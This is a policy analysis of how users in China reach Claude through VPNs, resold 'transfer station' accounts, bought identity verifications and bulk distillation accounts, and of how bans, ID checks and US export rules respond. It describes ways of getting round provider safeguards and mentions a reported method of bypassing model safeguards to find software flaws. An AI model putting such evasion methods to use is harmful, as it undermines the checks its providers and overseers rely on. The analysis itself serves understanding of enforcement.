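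| Photo ID and selfie | The checking firm's fees, and customers who refuse | A few minutes, sensitive data and the risk of a ban | An account in somebody else's name |

Blocking IP addresses is easy, but a VPN user can get around it in seconds by switching servers. The measure mostly works against people who make no effort to hide their location, such as those whose software called OpenAI directly from Chinese addresses until July 2024.

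### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million listed in the January edition for the previous six months. Neither edition includes a count of accounts linked to China. The 11.4 million bans cover every kind of violation, and even users in China may lose accounts for reasons other than location. 袁 describes a mainland user who had expected a ban over location for more than a year, but whose account Anthropic closed because its system flagged the user as a child.

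The total is also a count of accounts, not people. Suppose a transfer station needs 20 working accounts at any time. If each lasts 30 days, Anthropic will ban about 120 in half a year. If each lasts three days, it will ban about 1,200, but the station's customers may notice only a few interruptions. Bans could therefore rise tenfold without any fall in use, although the station would have to find over a thousand extra accounts.

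Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months and won 42,000, or 10.6%. This rate doesn't measure how many bans were mistakes, because nobody appeals for most accounts that a reseller registered in bulk, and plenty of real users probably give up. Some users who won their appeals also deserved their bans, since Chinese forum users have shared template appeal letters with invented explanations since at least 2024. The appeals are also a real expense for Anthropic. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 64 people working full-time for six months.

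Enforcement can look random to users. 袁 describes a paying customer who lost an account in January 2025, opened another with the same card and connection, and lost that one within a minute of subscribing. Anthropic then restored the old account with an apology, and it worked normally with the same card and connection. Another user reported in October that three accounts were still working on a computer set to Shanghai time and the Chinese language. This unpredictability may deter people who need Claude for their jobs, since a programmer can't plan work around an account that might disappear. Banned customers can still log in to export their data, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

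Bans could also cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. In its November IPO filing, the company estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its rules accounted for 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion revenue. 袁 assumes that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of this, which is plausible, but the estimate covers all countries without a breakdown.

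Anthropic won't necessarily lose all that money. Some banned customers will return through other accounts and keep paying. Others may have cost Anthropic more than they paid, because a station that splits a $200 subscription can extract usage worth many times that price. Anthropic has been renting expensive short-term computing capacity to meet demand, so closing those accounts might save it money.

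### Ownership checks reach the visible companies

Ownership checks remove fewer customers than account bans, but much larger ones. They seem to work best on products that anyone can inspect. ByteDance's coding tool Trae dropped Claude because of the ownership rule, while staff at Ant were allegedly still using corporate accounts ten months after Anthropic announced the rule. After those allegations, Anthropic expanded its detection systems and closed more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The rule hardly affects small transfer stations, because their accounts are in individuals' names and there are no shareholders to check. A reseller that signs enterprise contracts through a shell company is more exposed, but only if someone checks who owns the shell.

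The rule also blocks people who have done nothing to disguise themselves, such as a Korean engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Seoul. A more accurate check would still block the engineer, because the rule is meant to exclude people who work for Chinese-owned firms.

### A passport and a selfie

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identities this thoroughly. Users must show the physical document, because the system rejects scans and digital IDs. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check takes under five minutes.

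An Anthropic spokesman said in June that the identity checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page describes a broader scope, in which users may also be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks. Anthropic hasn't published how many people it has asked, or how many passed.

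Anthropic's rules depend on where a person is and who owns the person's employer. A passport shows neither. It shows citizenship, which doesn't matter under the rules. An ID and a selfie can establish that a real person is behind the account, and perhaps that the same person isn't behind 50 others. Identity checks should therefore be more useful against bulk registration than for determining whether somebody lives in China.

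Complaints from Russian citizens suggest that the mismatch has hurt genuine customers. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. He uploaded his passport two days after being charged for his subscription, and Anthropic immediately closed his account. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported much the same. Anthropic told one of them that staff had reviewed "a large number of signals" of violations, but didn't say what the violations were.

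Anthropic may have asked these users for documents because it already suspected them, but the timing suggests that the passport was also a factor. Some Chinese citizens reported bans after showing a Chinese passport, while others passed the check or kept their access, according to Meduza and EconoTimes. The many Chinese citizens who live legally in Japan or South Korea cannot be sure of passing, and no pass rates have been published.

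### How resellers responded

Sellers on Telegram began offering accounts that had supposedly passed the identity check. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, found accounts in Indonesians' names on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340), depending on the plan, according to SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026). The sellers gave no guarantee against a later ban.

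A user of RedNote, a Chinese social network, claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to sit for identity checks. Nobody has confirmed the story. Qian reported in May, from informal conversations and desk research, that agents were recruiting people in Africa and Latin America. In an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

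Other sellers offer documents made with AI, but forum users complain about the quality and warn that the sellers may keep customers' photographs. Most fraud appears to be less sophisticated. Persona examined more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026 and found that 76.5% of the attempts used no AI-generated images. But those selfies came from many industries, and they exclude any fakes that fooled Persona.

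There is little sign that the price of access rose after the checks began, as it should have if they had made accounts scarce. Qian found a usual price of one yuan per dollar of usage in May, a month after the checks began, and 안, writing in ZDNet Korea after Anthropic's September report, still put the price at a tenth of the official rate. But these are two rough figures, too few to show a trend. A station can also keep its price steady by substituting a cheaper model, so the price of genuine Claude may have risen without customers knowing.

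### Where banned users go

A customer who loses access to Claude may open another account, buy from a transfer station, switch to another US provider, or use a Chinese model. When enforcement in one place moves the activity somewhere else, criminologists call it displacement.

The Information reported one such switch in April. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in the week that Anthropic announced its identity checks, and by the weekend was using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The co-founder didn't know whether the new policy was the reason. OpenAI also bans users in China but didn't ask for ID at the time, so Anthropic's stricter check may just have moved a customer to a competitor.

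People also move from personal accounts to transfer stations. 袁 reports that in 2024 a Chinese user who had recovered a banned account wrote that he no longer dared to use Claude except through a station. This is worse for Anthropic, because it can no longer tell him apart from the station's other customers.

A fall in the number of accounts can overstate the fall in the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people in China each have a Claude account. After a crackdown, 200 keep theirs, 300 stop using Claude, and 500 move to stations that put 40 customers on each account. Anthropic would then see 213 accounts instead of 1,000, a fall of 79%, while the number of people using Claude would have fallen by only 30%.

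Nobody has published real figures on displacement, which would require following the same users before and after a crackdown. IANS reported in October that the resale market had expanded rapidly, but Claude's growing popularity could explain that rather than enforcement. Qian was still connecting through a VPN in May, and Anthropic had never asked her for ID.

### The case for strict enforcement

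Supporters of strict enforcement can accept nearly all of this and still argue that bans and identity checks are useful. Enforcement doesn't need to stop every programmer in Shanghai if having to get around it for thousands of accounts makes large-scale use too expensive or too unreliable.

The best evidence on what bans have achieved concerns distillation. According to 袁, Anthropic reported in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after the activity began. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If every account had lasted only two hours, keeping up that rate would have taken 42,000 new accounts a day. At 350 yuan each, the lowest price that HK01 found, those accounts would have cost about $2.1 million a day.

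This is close to the best case for Anthropic, because the company caught only some accounts that quickly, many accounts never face an identity check, and a lab buying in bulk would surely pay less. Still, a lab's costs rise with every account it loses, while a programmer who pays 350 yuan for an account that lasts three months spends less than four yuan a day.

The quick bans are weak evidence for country restrictions, however, because Anthropic's system caught those accounts by what their users asked Claude to do, not by where the users were. Identity checks support the system by making replacement accounts harder to get, but requiring a passport from someone who is debugging a website adds very little protection.

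### What delayed Zhipu's next model?

Reuters provided the first outside evidence that blocking distillation had slowed a Chinese lab. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and expected new US limits on computing power to push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

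According to the report, the safeguards had already helped to delay the model, and the new chip rule threatened to delay it further. The rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres, took effect only on 19 November. Data centres already serving Chinese customers also had 90 days to apply for a licence, according to *미국 기술 봉쇄에 중국 AI 개발 '급제동'* (김, 2026). The rule can therefore hardly explain why a model due in November wasn't ready.

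Older chip shortages could still explain some of it, because US export controls had limited Chinese labs for years. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November. Large training runs often overrun for ordinary technical reasons, and the word "partly" is consistent with those too.

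The source is one anonymous person. An insider might prefer to blame American companies for a delay that was Zhipu's own fault. But the explanation is somewhat more believable because it implies that Zhipu had been relying on distillation, which a loyal employee wouldn't want to advertise.

Even Zhipu might struggle to divide the delay between the two causes, because distilled data and chips can partly replace each other. A lab that can't collect worked solutions from Claude can have its own models attempt the same problems many times and keep the answers that pass a test, but this uses a lot of computing power. Suppose a training project needs 100 units of computing, the lab has 10 a week, and producing a substitute for the distilled data takes another 20. The project then takes 12 weeks instead of 10.

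| | Distilled data available | Distillation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full computing power | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Half the computing power | 20 weeks | 24 weeks |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, blocking distillation alone adds two weeks and halving computing power alone adds ten. Doing both adds 14 weeks, two more than the sum of the separate effects. Those extra two weeks result from the combination, so there is no correct way to assign them to one cause. The same problem would arise with real numbers. The combined effect also means that safeguards against distillation hurt a lab more when it is short of chips.

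Moonshot, which OpenAI and Anthropic have shut out, has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Earlier in the year, Zhipu allegedly gave up on Fable and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Moonshot seems to have found other models to copy more easily than it could find other chips. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and doubts that chips inside China could make up the difference. In July, Moonshot denied that its K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

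If a lab can switch to another US company's model, Anthropic's enforcement protects Claude more than it protects the American lead in AI. Switching may still slow the lab down if the other model is worse for its purpose. But a provider with weak safeguards can undo much of what the others achieve.

### What the restrictions feed

Qian makes the main argument on the other side, that geographic blocks, phone checks, card requirements and now selfies have each created a business for people who can get around them. She compares this to the Great Firewall, which turned VPNs into a cottage industry. In her view, blocking access rarely stops determined users but does raise the cost, which attracts people who specialise in lowering it.

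Identity checks have also created risks for people who have never used Claude. A villager who sells a face scan for a few dollars can't take it back, and a criminal could later use it to open a bank account or take out a loan in the villager's name.

The logs a transfer station keeps of its customers' requests can end up with the labs Anthropic most wants to keep out, as allegedly happened with SenseTime. If a coding job takes 200 requests, 15,000 programmers who each do one job a day through transfer stations produce 3 million exchanges a day, about as many as the Alibaba campaign at its peak. A lab that buys those logs doesn't need accounts of its own, which Anthropic could ban.

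The comparison overstates the danger somewhat. People running a distillation campaign can choose their questions, while logs contain whatever customers were working on, including much repetition. It is also unclear how much SenseTime bought. Still, every programmer who moves from a personal account to a station because of a ban may add to the supply of logs.

Qian also raises a safety problem. Anthropic looks for dangerous use partly by finding patterns across conversations and accounts, but relays hide which person sent each request. Someone planning a biological attack could hide among a station's customers just as a student does. Anthropic can still refuse the request, but banning the account wouldn't stop that person from trying again through another account.

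Price weakens this argument. Relay stations charge perhaps 15% of the official rate, so some customers would choose them even if Anthropic opened Claude to China. The Great Firewall would also still create demand for servers abroad. Lifting the restrictions would probably shrink the relay market, but it wouldn't end it.

### A student, a company and a lab

How strict a provider's checks should be depends on the user, and the case for strict checks on students and hobbyists is weak. Anthropic justifies its restrictions by citing legal compulsion, military use and distillation, which have little to do with a student's homework. According to 袁, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that AI companies could serve China through an API for useful work such as drug development while limiting military uses. Students are also the most likely to use transfer stations,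 because they have little money and need little access.

An established company has lawyers, and a reputation and contracts to protect, so a clear rule can change its behaviour even when the provider can't detect a breach. Trae's removal of Claude is the best example. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code may be another, if legal risk was part of the reason. The rule works less well on employees who buy their own subscriptions. Identity checks could catch some of them, but employees in Seoul and Tokyo who buy their own subscriptions would face the same checks.

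Labs that distil models are the hardest users to deter, because the outputs are worth far more to them than the accounts cost. But they also need millions of answers, which gives a provider many chances to notice them. Fast bans based on account behaviour make the most sense against these labs, and Zhipu's delay is modest evidence that such bans work. They would work better if Google, Meta and the cloud companies were equally strict, and if fewer ordinary users left conversations on resellers' servers for labs to buy.

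## What governments can enforce

A provider can close an account, but only a government can search an office in Beijing or seize a server in Tokyo, and only if somebody has broken a law that it enforces. Breaking Anthropic's terms of service isn't a crime in itself, so the obvious law for the US government to use is export control. That law applies only if an American company exports something when its model answers a question from Shanghai.

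### When an answer counts as an export

The US government has long held that export controls don't normally cover using an AI model remotely from abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods, software or technology leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands within one. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

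According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat foreigners' use of software on a company's US server as an export. This applied as long as they couldn't download the software and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that took this position and are still on the BIS website.

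When a programmer in Shanghai asks Claude to fix a bug, the model stays on its server and the programmer receives only text. That text could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted weapon part, but an ordinary bug fix doesn't. Such everyday use through a third country therefore breaks the AI company's rules but doesn't clearly break US export law.

The law is much stricter about hardware:

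| What a Chinese company gets | Is it an export? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced chip | Yes | Needs a licence, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in a third country |
| A copy of a model's weights | Yes, if somebody sends it abroad | Commerce never enforced its special control on weights and removed it in November |
| Time on advanced chips in a third country | Traditionally no | Since November, the chips need a licence if the data centre sells Chinese companies a lot of computing power |
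| Answers from a hosted model | Traditionally no | Commerce required a licence for two Anthropic models for 18 days in June |

The chip rule resembles Anthropic's ownership test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May confirming that the licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. A Beijing firm's office in Singapore counts as Chinese under both rules.

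Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without going through its maker. The Biden administration created a control on the weights of certain models in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the control. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its removal makes little difference to routed access, because Anthropic doesn't give its customers the weights.

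The same November rule covers rented chips. Until then, a data centre in Malaysia could generally give a Beijing lab internet access to chips that the lab couldn't legally buy. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The data centre has to look into who directly or indirectly owns its customers.

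"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule is therefore aimed at labs that train or run large models, and a start-up that rents a few dozen chips falls well below the threshold.

The US Commerce Department can set conditions on chip exports because someone has to ship the chips. Anthropic ships nothing to a Claude user in Shanghai, so the same method is hard to apply to model access.

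### Bills on remote access and customer checks

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use directly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. The Senate had not voted by the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) said the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law.

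The bill wouldn't ban anything by itself. The Commerce Department would have to decide which items, users and countries to cover. The bill's sponsors mostly talk about Chinese companies renting chips, and the policy institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. Because the bill was written for rented chips, it may not cover a Claude subscription.

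Rules on identifying customers have the same focus. A January 2026 chip rule requires certain buyers to screen their customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce, but reporting would be voluntary, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. That would cover a transfer station on a server rented from Amazon in Tokyo, but not one on a server rented from a Japanese company.

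### The White House memo of April 2026

The White House addressed routed access in a memorandum to the heads of government departments on 23 April 2026. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection.

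That number is close to the one Anthropic had published two months earlier, when it counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across three labs. The government may have had its own evidence, but the figure alone doesn't show that it did.

According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the memo commits the government to encouraging developers to share information, helping them detect distillation, and working out with them how to punish those responsible. It created no offence and no duty for anyone outside government. Three US agencies published a joint advisory in September in response to the same concern.

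Congress has considered penalties. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A milder bipartisan bill that followed in October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

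Sanctions have a big advantage over export controls because the government wouldn't need to argue that a model's answer is an export. It could penalise a lab for what it did with fraudulent accounts. It would still need to show which lab was behind those accounts, and so far most of that evidence is in the providers' private records. Sanctions also wouldn't stop an individual programmer in Hangzhou, who has no US bank account to freeze and whom the government wouldn't put on a sanctions list.

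### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce regularly sends these letters to chip companies, usually about a named customer. This one applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days before, and covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

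The concern was hacking. According to Mayer Brown, a US company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could help users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other companies' models.

The letter took Commerce into new legal territory in three ways:

- It treated the model itself as controlled technology. By definition, technology is information needed to make or use something else, and the letter didn't identify what that was.
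- It treated access through an API as a release of that technology, which contradicts the old advisory opinions.
- It relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for Canadians and Koreans too.

Mayer Brown also argues that Congress wouldn't be working on the Remote Access Security Act if Commerce already had this power. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down. Commerce withdrew the letter at the end of June, which may have left the court with little to decide.

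Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older Claude models kept working.

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In a letter dated 30 June, Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

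### How the order affected South Korea

Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, while its models were suspended. Reporters at the press conference mostly asked about the suspension, according to Shin in *Anthropic: "Export Controls Will Be Lifted Soon"*. The company's head of international business told them he was confident that the models would return within a few days, but Commerce took another 13 days to allow it.

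The Washington Post reported that US officials, while checking who had early access to Anthropic's models, found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic declined to comment. The report suggests that US officials were already considering South Korea as a possible route for Chinese access, through companies as well as servers. It doesn't establish that anyone in China used Mythos through that company, or that the suspicion caused the order.

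Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told reporters in Seoul that the order wasn't aimed at allies and wouldn't last. He advises South Korea to seek "guaranteed access" to American models instead of trying to match them (이, 2026, *한국, AI 주권보다 대체불가 파트너 노려야*). He thinks the country can get it by making itself indispensable to the United States, as it has done with high-bandwidth memory for AI chips.

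He was right that the order wouldn't last. The advice is more doubtful, because South Korea already produced much of that memory in June and its users still lost Fable 5. American users lost it too, so bargaining power wouldn't have helped the South Koreans unless Anthropic could tell users apart.

### Cutting off a country or checking its users

A government that wants to stop routed access by law can restrict whole countries or require providers to identify each user. The June order shows this choice, although it did not concern transfer stations.

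South Korea has perhaps 2.41 million monthly Claude users, according to the blog estimate mentioned earlier. Suppose 3% of them are really in China, a share chosen only for illustration. The first option, removing South Korea from the list of supported countries, would then cut off about 72,000 routed users and more than 2.3 million genuine ones, or about 32 genuine users for each routed one.

Even cutting off South Korea would achieve little. The 72,000 could switch to a server in Japan within seconds, while a bank in Seoul that had built its software on Claude would have to rebuild it. A government would then have to cut off Japan, Singapore and eventually the United States, where Team Cymru found 304 relays with Chinese and Hong Kong customers. The June suspension of Fable 5 left no exit country only because it cut off every user.

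The suspension also gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that customers of the aggregator OpenRouter used 25 trillion tokens of Chinese models in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May. The suspension doesn't explain the whole increase. Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth of the price of American ones, Z.ai released a strong new model in the middle of the month, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. But a company that has just lost a model overnight will probably want a second supplier, and Washington can't switch off a model that the company can download.

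The other option is to check users, in which case the law's criteria matter. Anthropic's own rules don't consider nationality, but the June letter barred people solely for being foreign, which shut out every Korean in Seoul.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A passport wouldn't always show who is allowed access, because US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a French engineer with a green card is allowed access but her colleague on a work visa isn't. Checking is harder for apps built on the API, because Anthropic may know the company that built an app but nothing about its users.

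A government that wanted to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities could avoid much of this. It could keep ordinary models widely available and strictly check the few users of the strongest one, roughly as Commerce did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Checking a few hundred organisations is feasible. This would protect against foreign intelligence services seeking hacking tools, but it wouldn't stop distillation of the ordinary models.

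### What South Korea, Japan and Singapore could do

A relay in Seoul is subject to South Korean law, regardless of the US government's view of it. Reporting on the relay trade mostly covers the United States, China and the AI companies. It doesn't establish whether South Korea, Japan or Singapore bans reselling access to foreign AI models, whether hosting firms there must identify their customers, or whether police in any of the three have opened a case over a relay.

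General criminal law covers part of the trade. Japan's law against unauthorised computer access makes it an offence to use someone else's login without permission, which should cover a stolen API key. Japanese police used this law against relays in November 2014, when they arrested people at companies that ran relay servers for customers in China, on suspicion of using other people's broadband logins to connect. South Korea and Singapore also have laws against unauthorised access.

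A station that pays for its own subscriptions is harder to prosecute, because it opened the accounts itself and a prosecutor would have to argue that breaking the provider's terms makes the access unauthorised. South Korean courts have been cautious about similar arguments. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of people at the hotel-booking company Yeogi Eottae, who had collected data from the servers behind a rival's app without the rival's consent. Obstructing a business by deception is also a crime in Japan and South Korea, and opening thousands of accounts in false names might qualify. The offence would not have been used this way before, so a prosecution could fail.

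Providers can also sue a station for breach of contract if they can find out who runs it. The hosting firm is most likely to know. Anthropic sees an IP address in Tokyo and the time of a request, while the hosting firm knows who pays for the server, or at least what name the customer gave. A law requiring hosting firms to verify customers' names would make their records more useful.

Such a law would require paperwork from every small business that rents a server, and a relay station could still rent one through a shell company or a paid front man. The law wouldn't help with residential proxies, because their exit addresses don't belong to hosting firms. Some operators would move to another country, so a check that only Japan imposed would probably shift relays to South Korea before it shut many down.

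The three governments also have little reason to act, since the stations' customers are mostly in China and the company harmed is American. They have more reason to pursue crimes with local victims, such as hijacking home routers and stealing company keys, and police could do so without taking a position on who may use Claude.

Washington could give third-country governments another reason to act. In the November chip rule, BIS warns it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Singapore is one of five countries that now need a licence for advanced US chips because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Japan and South Korea aren't on that list.

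But the warning concerns evasion of the chip rule. A transfer station needs no advanced chips, because it only passes text back and forth, which the cheapest rented server can do. Singapore could police every AI data centre on its territory perfectly and still host thousands of transfer stations. The United States could threaten the same consequences over transfer stations, but its demands would be more persuasive if it first dealt with those on servers in its own territory.

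### Why Beijing objects too

On 8 June 2026, four days before the Commerce letter, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about AI relay services on its official WeChat account. The ministry, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said that unqualified operators might store customers' data without proper encryption, so that others could steal or sell it. *클로드·GPT 몰래 쓰다 털릴라"…中, AI 우회접속 시장 경고* (장, 2026) reports the warning, citing the South China Morning Post. The ministry also said that relay services might supply cheaper models than customers ordered, or hide backdoors that let someone take over an account or watch a developer's computer.

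The warnings about customers' data and substituted models fit what researchers have found. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms. Those platforms can't offer Claude to the Chinese public, so a programmer who followed the advice would in practice have to use a Chinese model.

American officials object to these requests because a Chinese lab can train on the model's answers, while Chinese officials object because a prompt may send a company's source code or somebody's personal data to an American server.

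The Chinese and US governments also have access to different evidence. The Chinese authorities can see connections leaving the country and can demand payment records from WeChat and Alipay, while an American court can order Anthropic to hand over its account records. Together, the two governments could probably trace most relay traffic from the customer to the model. They seem very unlikely to cooperate while Washington accuses Chinese labs of theft and Beijing calls the accusation baseless.

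China could do a lot on its own because the sellers, their customers and the payments are largely within its borders. Yet according to ChinaTalk, the authorities mostly leave small stations alone. One plausible reason is that a thorough crackdown, unlike the ministry's public warning, would take away a tool that many Chinese programmers think is the best available and would hurt Chinese labs that want its answers.

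The authorities have been more forceful where a large company may have exposed other people's data, as in the internet regulator's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot. If Anthropic's allegation is true, the labs could be in serious trouble under Chinese law, which requires a company to inform people and generally get their separate consent before sending their personal data abroad. The Information's report of the investigation relies on anonymous sources, and an investigation doesn't mean the regulator believes Anthropic.

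The case is also difficult for Beijing because the Ministry of Commerce has denied that Chinese companies distilled American models. If the regulator finds that DeepSeek or Moonshot sent their users' data to Claude, it will confirm part of Anthropic's account with evidence that no American investigator could get.
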